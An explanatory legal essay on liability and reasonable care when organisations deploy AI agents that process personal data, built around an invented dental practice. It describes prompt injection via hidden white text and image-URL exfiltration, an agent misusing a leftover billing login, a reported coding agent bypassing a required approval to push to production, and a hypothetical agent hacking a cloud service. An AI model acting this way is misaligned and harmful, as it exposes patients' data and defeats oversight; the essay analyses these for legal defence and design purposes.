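# Reasonable care when deploying AI agents that handle personal data

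## AI agents, personal data and the legal words for care

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Businesses use agents to answer customers and search records, and individuals use them to manage their inboxes and pay bills. Much of this work involves personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, and a mistake can send someone's medical history to a stranger within seconds. The law generally requires "reasonable care", "appropriate measures" or "reasonable security" rather than listing the safeguards an agent needs. A court or regulator then judges, usually after the event, whether an organisation did enough.

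The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to use and sets its task and permissions. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The data subject is the person the data is about, who often has no dealings with either.

*Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), an issue brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, traces the concept of an agent to the 1950s and notes that in its broadest sense it covers even an automatic email reply. An automatic reply follows a fixed rule, but with recent agents, people supply the task and leave the steps to the software. In Berrick's example, a business asks for a six-month sales forecast. The agent may determine that it needs the last two years' figures, fetch them, find errors in them and turn instead to other documents that nobody told it to open. The important change for privacy is that no one fixes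 in advance which data a task will touch.

Agents of this kind reached ordinary subscribers in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information. On 2 December OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are also on by default in the company's Enterprise product, so an organisation may become a deployer without deciding to.

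### One email, step by step

In an invented example, a dental group with 40,000 patients deploys an agent that reads each incoming email, looks up the sender in the patient records and replies. The agent uses another company's language model over the internet, and it sends its replies without a member of staff reading them first. The same facts would fall under different laws depending on whether the group was in Manchester or in Ohio.

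Without access to the records, the agent could do little more than tell patients to ring the practice. The records are health data, which European law classes as special category data and protects more strictly than ordinary personal data such as a delivery address.

One Monday, a patient named Ruth writes to reschedule her Thursday extraction. She mentions that her doctor has put her on blood thinners and asks whether her sister, also a patient, could have the Thursday slot.

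The agent starts with the group's standing instruction and Ruth's email. The instruction is to answer patients, keep the diary full and pass anything urgent to a dentist. Only the instruction comes from the group, but the language model receives both as text. The email brings in more personal data than the task requires, including Ruth's medication, her sister's name and whatever is in the older messages quoted below. Attachments can add more. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a set of guidelines from Spain's data protection regulator, warns that hidden metadata in such material can reveal authors, locations and editing histories.

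The agent then sends both texts to the language model, which returns a plan: find Ruth's record, check the treatment, look for free slots, and draft a reply. Because the model runs on another company's servers, Ruth's email has now left the group's own systems, before the agent has done anything a patient would notice.

The plan also determines how much data the agent will process in the rest of the task. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on a guest list can download the list, and so process the data of everybody on it, or ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the dental agent can retrieve only the free slots from the diary, or the whole of Thursday with every patient's name and treatment. Unless the group decides between these through its instructions and the design of the diary tool, the choice will depend on the model's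 plan.

The agent then carries out the plan through tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program, here the patient database, and the answer it returns. The request contains Ruth's name and date of birth, and the answer contains her record. The agent passes the record to the language model so that the model can produce the next step. A single look-up thus creates one copy of her record inside the agent and another at the model company.

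Calls to outside services deserve particular scrutiny. The AEPD describes them as partial outputs, which send data out in the middle of a task in messages that the user and even the organisation may never see. If the agent checks a public website for advice on blood thinners and extractions, the query reveals little unless it includes Ruth's name, which would let the website's owner learn something about her health. Agents that work by looking at a screen take in even more data. Berrick mentions agents that fill a shopping cart by taking screenshots of a browser window, which could let an observer infer intimate details of the user's life.

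A language model on its own retains nothing from one task to the next, so developers add memory as a separate component. Short-term memory holds the exchange in progress. Long-term memory lasts across tasks and can hold facts about people, examples of how the agent handled earlier cases, and working rules it has refined. Memory makes an agent better at its job, but if the agent keeps Ruth's case as a model for handling cancellations, it may use the information about her blood thinners when it answers somebody else. The AEPD raises the same worry about a customer service agent, and asks whether such an agent needs to store past customers' personal data at all.

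The audit log, which is separate from working memory, records what an agent read, decided and did so that others can check it. The group will want a log if anyone questions its conduct. But a full log contains the emails, the records and the drafts, so it is another store of patient data to guard. If an organisation uses one language model for several tasks, the model's logs can gather personal data from all of them in one place, possibly at an outside company.

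Finally, the agent moves the appointment and sends the reply. The reply is the one transfer of data that everybody had in mind when the group bought the system. Staff can correct a wrong diary entry but cannot recall an email, so if the reply to Ruth mentions what her sister is having done on Thursday, they cannot undo the disclosure. By then, Ruth's remark about blood thinners may be stored in the mailbox, the agent's long-term memory, its log, the model company's log and the quoted text beneath the reply.

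### Three kinds of failure

Suppose that a week later one patient's record turns up in a stranger's inbox. How it got there may matter a great deal to a court or regulator, even if it hardly matters to the patient.

An outsider may have manipulated the agent into acting against the group. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, somebody sends the practice an email with a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward patient records to an outside address. The receptionist doesn't see the line, and the attack can work without anyone clicking on anything, because the agent only has to process the message. In a less noticeable version, the planted text makes the agent request an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the image's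 web address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log.

The dental group has left itself badly exposed to this, because its agent reads mail from anyone, can open sensitive records, and acts without supervision. The AEPD uses an email-reply agent with exactly these properties as its example of a configuration that organisations should not allow.

The agent may also have made a mistake without any attacker, using only tool calls that the group permitted. For example, two patients share a name, the agent opens the wrong record, and Ruth receives somebody else's drug history. Long tasks make this worse because errors compound. In the AEPD's illustration, an agent sends a database a badly written query, treats the incomplete results as complete, then draws false conclusions and carries out the wrong tasks.

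If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). For a practice that receives 200 emails a day, each requiring a ten-step task, that would mean around 19 flawed tasks daily. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as a clumsy sentence or an appointment slot that was already taken, but the practice cannot tell beforehand which ones will cause harm.

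An agent can also go beyond its permissions. Suppose the dental agent is looking for patients to fill a cancelled slot and finds a billing-system login that a receptionist once supplied for a different job. It uses the login to identify patients who pay privately, then writes to them. No outsider is involved, and the agent does fairly well at its goal of filling the diary. The AEPD discusses such behaviour as misalignment, its term for an agent pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user, the organisation or the law. It separately recommends preventing an agent from accessing credentials provided for one purpose while it works on another.

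The law may treat these cases differently because each invites a different defence. After an attack, the group can blame a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing, and the outcome will depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the group's position would have expected harm of that general kind. When the agent makes a mistake within its permissions, the group has nobody else to blame, except perhaps the developer, and attention falls on how the group tested and checked the agent. When an agent oversteps its permissions, the group may argue that the act was not the group's own, much as employers do when an employee does something outside the job. That argument looks weak if the group left the login within the agent's reach.

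In practice the categories overlap. The AEPD classifies threats by whether the data processing behind them was authorised, and it puts misalignment in the authorised group, alongside ordinary error. This is reasonable, because the organisation did authorise the agent to run. How far an agent can exceed its permissions also depends on how broad they are. If an agent has been given access to everything, it cannot gain unauthorised access, and the failure that needs examining is the decision to grant it that access.

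### Reasonable, appropriate, reasonable again

"Reasonable care" is a term from negligence, the branch of civil law under which people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court decides a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken against foreseeable harm.

The phrase "appropriate measures" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The UK has its own version. Article 24 requires the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", given the processing and its risks to people, and to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 25, on data protection by design, also requires the controller to consider the state of the art and the cost of implementing the measures.

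American law uses the phrase "reasonable security." The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, treats seriously inadequate data security as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and several state laws explicitly require reasonable security.

All three formulas require precautions but do not require an organization to prevent all harm. Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant must pay for harm even without proof that anyone was careless. The dental group could lose a patient's record and still have met its duty. It could also fall short without losing anything, because a regulator can object to missing safeguards before anyone is harmed, although a negligence claim requires actual harm.

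A legal test based on precautions suits a technology that nobody can make faultless. The AEPD tells organisations to assume that failures will happen as their systems grow more complex, and to design the work so that a failure does limited damage. It is equally critical of piling up safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

The GDPR also contains rules that apply no matter how careful the group is. For example, the group may not process health data unless one of the regulation's exceptions applies.

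To get a first estimate of what care requires, the AEPD suggests setting the technology aside and asking how the law would treat the same work if an office assistant or an outside agency did it. The comparison is useful because a receptionist who answered Ruth would also read her record, and a persuasive caller could fool a receptionist too. But a receptionist does not send a copy of each record to a software company or act on white text that people cannot see. A deployer's extra precautions have to address these differences.

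Few official statements deal specifically with AI agents so far. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its January 2026 report, *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, that organisations are responsible for the data protection compliance of any agentic AI they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. Its examples of poor implementation include systems with no clear purpose, with connections to databases their tasks do not need, or with no means to monitor or stop them. But according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO expressly states that the report is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations". The Spanish guidelines are much more detailed, but they do not bind courts either. Ireland's Data Protection Commission may publish more. It said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had spent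 recent weeks engaging with several of the global technology companies it supervises about AI agents and the training of related models.

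## Who is responsible for what an agent does with the data

Suppose the agent sends Ruth's drug history to a stranger and she complains. The dental group would have a weak legal defence if it blamed the agent for failing to check every recipient as instructed, even if that is what happened. An agent cannot owe a duty, pay compensation or answer to a regulator, so Ruth would bear the loss if courts accepted the defence.

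### "The agent did it"

The UK regulator, the ICO, holds developers and deployers responsible for what their agents do. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the ICO's January 2026 report, states that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves, but holds them responsible because they control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO's Richard Nevinson also said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

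California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the dental group had a practice in Sacramento, neither the group nor the company that sold it the agent could use that argument against Ruth.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the section's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The group could argue that the seller's faulty update did most of the damage. Ruth would still have to prove her case in the ordinary way. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, developers and users are liable in negligence if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard.

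This section of the law may prove narrower than it looks. Defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and the same facts could support either argument. Plaintiffs have begun to rely on the section, so courts may soon have to distinguish between the two arguments.

The closest European authority is *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a company's attempt to blame an employee. In November 2018, a German lawyer told juris, which runs a legal database, to stop using his data for marketing. He received two leaflets addressed to him in January and another in May, after he had complained again. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee may have failed to follow instructions.

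Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller whose infringement causes damage must pay compensation unless it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The Court held that a controller cannot meet this test by pointing to an employee's failure. Controllers must ensure that their staff follow instructions, so showing that the instructions were correct is not enough. The controller must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage.

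The case did not concern software, and some of the Court's reasoning does not fit it. The Court relied on Article 29, which covers "any person acting under the authority of the controller", and on Article 32(4), which covers only a "natural person". An AI agent is neither, so a deployer could argue that the question remains open.

The reasoning should still apply in substance to AI agents. The Court took its causation test from an earlier case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, in which the wrongdoers were outsiders. If a controller cannot escape liability merely by blaming a criminal or a disobedient employee, it is hard to see why it could do so by blaming its own software. The agent is also one of the means the controller has chosen for processing data, so the duty to take appropriate measures applies directly to the agent's design and settings, without relying on Article 29.

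A deployer may even have fewer excuses than an employer. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller could still argue that an employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, a point the Court did not address. That argument could cover a receptionist who sells patient records to pay off a debt, but it is harder to apply to an agent that uses a forgotten login to fill the diary, because the agent is still pursuing the group's goal.

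The Court describes Article 82 as a fault-based regime, rather than strict liability, in which the controller bears the burden of proof on fault. The claimant must still show actual damage, however slight. Because the ruling postdates Brexit, an English court may take account of it but need not follow it.

### Employees and legal agents

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

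Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that somebody else has committed. Software cannot commit a legal wrong because it owes nobody a duty, so the claimant has to show that the deployer itself was at fault.

Replacing a receptionist with software could make a negligence claim harder to win. Suppose a careless receptionist emails Ruth's record to a stranger. Assuming the law recognises a duty of care at all, the group must pay even if it trained and supervised the receptionist well. If an agent makes the same mistake, Ruth has to show that the group was careless in choosing, configuring or checking the agent. Courts might remove this difference by extending vicarious liability to software by analogy. Under the GDPR the difference is much smaller, because in both cases the controller has to prove that it was not responsible.

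Under agency law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, called the principal, and what the agent does within that authority binds the principal. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports discussions about whether similar rules could cover software. IMDA had convened a working group of more than 20 Singapore lawyers, academics and officials. The members agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. They briefly considered holding a deployer responsible for having authorised the agent's actions, then chose to concentrate on contract and negligence.

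When an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its actions as those of whoever gave the instructions. It is harder to say whose intention lies behind an action that departs from them. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. One side tried to undo the trades, arguing that the other had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code, and let the trades stand. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error.

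The majority's method suits a program with fixed rules, but a language model may do something that no programmer or user contemplated. This affects personal data whenever an agent clicks "accept". The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter contracts on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack, for example to gain access to a news site. It is unsettled whether such a click binds the user.

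### Controllers and processors, service by service

European data protection law avoids much of this difficulty by placing the main responsibility on the controller, which decides why and how to process the data. A processor is an organisation that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. Both labels apply to particular operations, so one company can be a processor for some of its work and a controller for the rest.

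The AEPD assigns the roles by asking, for each outside service the agent uses, what the relationship would be if the organisation used that service without AI. It then checks whether the agent sends or collects anything extra. An agent that runs entirely on the organisation's own machines doesn't need this analysis, but most agents depend on outside services.

For the dental group, the method gives roughly the following results. The booking site appears twice because such sites work in different ways.

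| Organisation | What it does with the data | Likely role | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental group | Decides that an agent will answer patients and manage the diary | Controller | Giving the agent more freedom would not |
| Agent vendor | Runs the agent as a service for the group | Processor | Using patients' emails to develop its own products |
| Model provider | Receives emails and records, and returns the next step | Processor, usually as the vendor's subcontractor | Using the same text to train its models |
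| Booking site that only hosts the group's diary | Stores and changes appointments as the group directs | Processor | Marketing to the patients |
| Booking site with its own patient accounts | Runs a service that patients join directly | Separate controller | Handling some bookings purely for the group |
| Public drug information site | Answers a general question about blood thinners | None | Receiving a query that identifies Ruth |

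The AEPD's closest example to the second kind of booking site is a clinic whose agent sends treatment details to a patient's insurer. The insurer uses them for its own contract with the patient, so the clinic and the insurer are both controllers, and each has its own duties to the patient. The clinic needs a lawful ground for sending the details, and the insurer needs one for using them.

A language model provider can have a data protection role because of staff data, even when no patient data is involved. Suppose the group uses the model to translate a leaflet. If the provider cannot link the request to anyone, it has no such role. If it saves the request in a receptionist's history so that the model has context next time, it becomes a processor of the receptionist's data.

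The method depends on the controller knowing which services the agent will use. The AEPD expects controllers to document the data flows and identify each third party's role. A controller cannot do this if the agent can pick any website mid-task. A deployer can therefore complete the analysis only if it limits the agent to services it has already examined.

Some of this may change in the UK. The ICO has asked who counts as a controller when agents are involved, as part of its work on a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

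In *Case C-683/21* (2023), which concerned a mobile app that a Lithuanian public health body wanted, the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The regulator cannot fine the controller if the processor acted for its own purposes, or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had accepted. A fine requires intent or negligence, but the controller's management need not have known about the infringement, as IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* explains.

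The dental group might claim that it never accepted the agent's use of the billing login. That claim would be more convincing if the vendor had secretly added the feature than if the group had left the login where the agent could access it.

### The contract with the vendor

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of appropriate measures, and it requires a binding written contract. The UK GDPR has the same rule. The contract must state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data and the categories of people concerned. It must also oblige the vendor to:

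- process the data only on the group's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality
- take the security measures that Article 32 requires
- use subcontractors only with the group's written authorisation, and hold them to the same data protection obligations
- help the group respond to data subjects' requests and meet its duties on security, breach notification and impact assessments
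- delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the group chooses
- give the group the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits

The term "documented instructions" is hard to apply to an agent. An instruction such as "Keep the diary full" sets a goal without specifying which records the agent may read to achieve it. If the contract contains nothing more specific, the group and the vendor may later disagree about whether the agent departed from its instructions. They can avoid some of these disputes by listing the systems the agent may use and the tasks it may use them for.

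The rule on subcontractors matters because vendors can switch language models. If the group has given a general authorisation, the vendor must tell the group before changing model providers so that the group can object. The vendor also stays fully liable to the group if the model provider fails to meet its data protection obligations. The deletion clause should cover the agent's long-term memory, the logs and any copies at the model provider.

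Whether a vendor is a processor depends on what it does with the data, even if the contract says otherwise. A vendor that decides to use patients' emails for its own purposes becomes the controller for that use. The AEPD notes that such reuse may be lawful in some cases, but it expects the original controller to check for it and assess the terms before sending any data.

The AEPD also thinks that paperwork is sometimes not enough. Depending on the impact on data subjects, a controller should test the service and study incidents that other controllers have reported. The AEPD even suggests using agents to check whether many suppliers are keeping to terms that change constantly. This could be an improvement for a dental group that would otherwise never reread those terms.

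### Should developers or deployers bear the burden?

Deployers and developers can each foresee risks that the other cannot. The dental group knows that its agent reads health records and that some patients share a name. A model developer serves thousands of different businesses and cannot anticipate what every diary contains. Some members of IMDA's group would therefore expect developers to deal with general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and hostile prompts, and leave the rest to deployers. But a developer can learn from its own tests how often a model ignores an instruction, and a dental group will not know unless the developer tells it. So IMDA lists disclosing such weaknesses among the reasonable measures a developer could take.

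The developer, vendor and deployer also have different powers to fix a fault. Only the developer can retrain the model. The vendor chooses the tools and builds the approval steps, while the deployer sets permissions and can decide not to use an agent for a given job. One member of the group described a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering to make the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and put the change into production.

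This is good evidence that a deployer's safeguards can fail, which supports placing more of the burden on developers. It does less to excuse the deployer, because if the agent could get around the approval, it was not a secure technical barrier, and either the vendor or the deployer could have built a better one.

Ability to pay is another consideration. A large developer can usually absorb a loss more easily than a dental group and can spread the cost over all its customers. It also tends to write the contracts. IMDA's group worried that each company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore the whole risk. Ruth is in an even worse position because she generally cannot enforce a contract between other people. But if developers paid for every loss, deployers would have less reason to be careful about where they used agents.

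The GDPR lets Ruth claim her entire loss from any controller or processor that is responsible for it. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. This seems sensible for Ruth, who knows her dentist and may never have heard of the model provider.

This arrangement works less well for the group, which must then prove what went wrong inside another party's system. Some of IMDA's members thought this would be nearly impossible with machine-learned software. Others pointed out that courts have long dealt with difficult evidence and divided fault. The arrangement also doesn't cover a developer whose model the group downloads and runs itself. That developer never processes the patients' data, so a claim against it would have to rest on negligence or,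 where it applies, strict product liability.

### A personal agent in a private mailbox

Suppose Ruth connects a personal agent to her own inbox. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and its preamble gives private correspondence as an example. If Ruth asks the agent to sort messages from her family, she is probably exempt.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Ruth could also lose the exemption if her agent published her friends' details, or if she used it for work. A dentist who connects an agent to a mailbox containing patients' messages is not engaged in a purely personal activity, even if she pays for the agent herself.

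The exemption protects only the individual. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such private activities, so Ruth's exemption does not cover the provider of her agent.

Ruth's correspondents are in the weakest position. A friend who writes to her about a miscarriage has not agreed to let an AI company process the message and may never find out that it did. The Spanish regulator AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, advice for private users that Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) covered on 27 October, says that users' own permission does not let them do whatever they like with other people's information, and that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed an agent to take. It adds that data an agent leaves with a shop or booking site stays there until the user asks that company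 to delete it. Ruth's friend could hardly make such a request, since she would not know which companies to ask.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on 4 December 2026 that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to private data, and that the other people in those conversations are likely to be unaware of this. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The regulator says that they have committed not to do so, and that such training does not comply with the GDPR. It also told them not to train on special category data unless they fully comply with the law.

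The statement is expressly limited to the use of personal data to train AI models. It does not establish whether an agent may read a message from the user's friend to answer it, or what the user owes the friend. The regulator says it will continue to assess other data protection issues with agents.

An exemption from the GDPR does not rule out a negligence claim. IMDA's group tested this with an invented user, Alice, who tells her agent to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The document holding her details is on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the service to get the document and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would have consulted Alice, but she was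 asleep and the class might have filled up.

The group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. It doubted that such a user should have to watch the agent constantly, since constant supervision would be a heavy burden with an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. It also considered that Alice, the agent's provider and the model developer might all have taken reasonable care. In that case a negligence claim would fail, and the people whose documents leaked would bear their own losses.

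## How negligence law decides whether care was reasonable

Suppose Ruth sues the dental group for negligence after its agent emails her record to a stranger. She must prove that the group had a duty to take care of her data, that it breached this duty by taking too little care, and that the breach caused damage the law recognises. The Supreme Court of Georgia (2020) set out these elements in a case that patients brought against a hacked orthopaedic clinic. Claims over leaked data often fail on duty or damage before a court examines the defendant's safeguards, so there are few rulings on how much care is enough.

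### Whether there is a duty at all

The strongest American authority for a duty of care is *Dittman v. UPMC*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 2018. UPMC, a Pittsburgh medical centre, required its staff to supply details such as Social Security and bank account numbers. The employees alleged that thieves stole the data of all 62,000 current and former staff and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. They also alleged that UPMC had failed to encrypt the data properly, set up adequate firewalls or check who was logging in.

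The trial court dismissed the claim. It feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, found no generally accepted standard for protecting data, and observed that UPMC was itself a victim of the crime. The Supreme Court disagreed and applied to these new facts the old rule that people whose own actions create a risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC argued that it had merely held the data and failed to stop a stranger's crime. The Court replied that collecting the data and storing it on an internet-accessible system without adequate security were actions that created the risk.

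The thieves' crime did not remove the duty either. A criminal's intervention normally relieves a careless defendant of responsibility, but not if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone might exploit the situation. The same reasoning would make it hard for the dental group to blame whoever planted an instruction in an email. The risk of connecting an agent to both a public mailbox and patient records is at least as obvious as the risk of keeping a payroll database.

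The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) describes *Dittman* as the first state supreme court decision formally recognising such a duty. The case concerned employees. At that stage the Court had to accept their allegations as true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

Other American courts have refused to recognise a duty. In 2010 an Illinois appeals court considered a mailing that disclosed personal information about more than 1,700 former Chicago school employees. The state legislature had required organisations only to notify people of such disclosures, and the court declined to add a duty to prevent them. The Pennsylvania court thought its own state's notification law was irrelevant to whether such a duty existed, because a duty to report a breach does not determine what an organisation must do beforehand.

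Georgia's courts have reached different results on whether organizations have a duty to protect personal data. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court found no duty after the Department of Labor accidentally disclosed a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of thousands of people who had applied for benefits or other services, according to *Georgia Supreme Court Clarifies There Is No Duty to Safeguard Personal Information*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2019). In October 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals revived a negligence claim against a urology practice over a 2021 breach involving more than 79,000 patients and employees, Bloomberg Law reported in *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025). The plaintiffs had alleged that medical identity theft was a growing crime and that the practice knew of the risk. Berlinger and Cole (2025) explain in *Emerging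 issues in data breach litigation* that these allegations were enough to establish a duty at such an early stage.

A dental group in Atlanta might still rely on the 2019 ruling if its AI agent emailed the wrong file, because that case also involved an accidental disclosure. But it would be strange if a practice had a duty to protect its patients from hackers but not from its own mistakes.

English law is less favourable to claimants in negligence. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sought £5,000 after attackers installed malware on 5,930 tills at the retailer Dixons Carphone, potentially reaching data about 14 million people. The High Court rejected his negligence claim. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court quotes the judge as finding "neither need nor warrant" for a duty of care where data protection legislation already imposed duties. The law firm Wiggin notes that the judge also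 found that being a customer did not create a close enough relationship for such a duty. Warren's claim under the data protection statute survived.

Legislation explains some of the difference. Georgia has no general privacy statute, and Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes its courts as developing data protection duties without one. In England, a customer can still have a statutory claim if the judge finds no duty in negligence.

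Warren also sued for misuse of private information. He lost because that claim requires a "positive action" by the defendant, even if an unintentional one, and a hacked retailer takes no such action. If Ruth sued in Manchester, she could argue that the dental group did take one when its system emailed her record to a stranger. A prompt injection is less clear, since an outsider causes the disclosure but the group's own system sends the email.

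### How much precaution is enough

If there is a duty, an American jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that juries consider how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were available. They should judge the defendant on what it knew or should have known at the time.

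Judge Learned Hand turned these considerations into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk. The barge owner's attendant had been ashore for about 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving the barge unattended. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if:

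B < P × L

He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour.

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the formula needs a small change. If a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a loss from P₀ to P₁, the expected yearly loss falls from P₀ × L to P₁ × L. Omitting the safeguard is careless if it costs less than that reduction:

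B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

When a safeguard removes the risk completely, P₁ is zero and this becomes Hand's formula.

The following figures for the dental group are invented. Suppose a leak of all 40,000 patient records would cause $150 of harm per patient, or $6 million in total. The group could buy a recipient check, a program that blocks any email containing patient data unless the recipient's address matches the one in the patient's record. It could then add a backup check that repeats the comparison using separately written software.

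| Safeguard | Yearly risk of a leak | Expected loss avoided each year | Yearly cost | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient check | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | 1.8% × $6 million = $108,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Backup check | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.1% × $6 million = $6,000 | $60,000 | No |

A court should judge each precaution by what it adds to the others. Together, the recipient check and the backup check cost $90,000 and avoid $114,000 of expected loss, so a claimant could make the backup check look justified by combining the two. But the recipient check accounts for $30,000 of the cost and $108,000 of the avoided loss, so the group would be spending another $60,000 on the backup check to save $6,000.

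A safeguard can also reduce the size of the loss. Suppose the group limited the agent to 400 records a day and could spot any leak within a day. A leak would then cost at most $60,000, and if the yearly risk of a leak were still 2%, the expected yearly loss would fall from $120,000 to $1,200.

Nobody knows these probabilities. Agents like the dental group's have a short track record, and attackers change their methods, so past incidents are a poor guide. The group can still work out how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the answer. If the true risks were a fifth of those in the table, the recipient check would save $21,600 a year, less than the $30,000 it costs. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of five about a technology this new. If the risks were ten times those in the table, the backup check would save $60,000 and break even.

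The loss is just as hard to estimate, because a disclosed diagnosis can't be replaced like a bank card. With the probabilities in the table, the recipient check is worth buying if the average harm exceeds about $42 per patient, and the backup check only if it exceeds $1,500. The average harm might well be that high at a sexual health clinic, so the same agent could require more safeguards there than at a dental practice.

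Courts can struggle to put a figure on this kind of harm. After a breach at the software vendor Accellion, a California federal judge limited a class action to nominal damages and refused to widen it after the plaintiffs brought in a new damages expert, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*. If L included only the losses that courts compensate, a deployer could defend weak safeguards by arguing that its patients' distress would not be compensated. It would be fairer to include all the harm a reasonable person would want to prevent.

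Abungu cites Gregory Keating's view that tort law should prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible rather than defer to cost-benefit analysis. Keating's argument matters less for a leak, which rarely injures anyone physically, than for an agent that enters the wrong medication in Ruth's record.

### Industry custom and broken statutes

A defendant can be negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges carrying coal sank in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Working radio receivers would have brought weather warnings to the tugs towing them in time, but few tug owners supplied radios. The court still found the tugs unfit for the voyage. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

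There is hardly any settled custom for AI agents yet. If most dental practices let agents send emails unsupervised, that would be some evidence that the group acted reasonably by doing the same, but a jury could decide that all of them were careless. Evidence that the group did less than its competitors would be damaging, because their use of a safeguard suggests that it was available and affordable. The UPMC employees made this kind of allegation when they claimed that their employer had failed to meet current industry standards for data security.

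Breaking a statute can also help prove carelessness. In many American states, an unexcused breach of a safety law automatically counts as negligence if the law is meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Other states let the jury treat the breach as evidence of negligence. Obeying a statute does not prove that the defendant took reasonable care, since the statute may set only a minimum.

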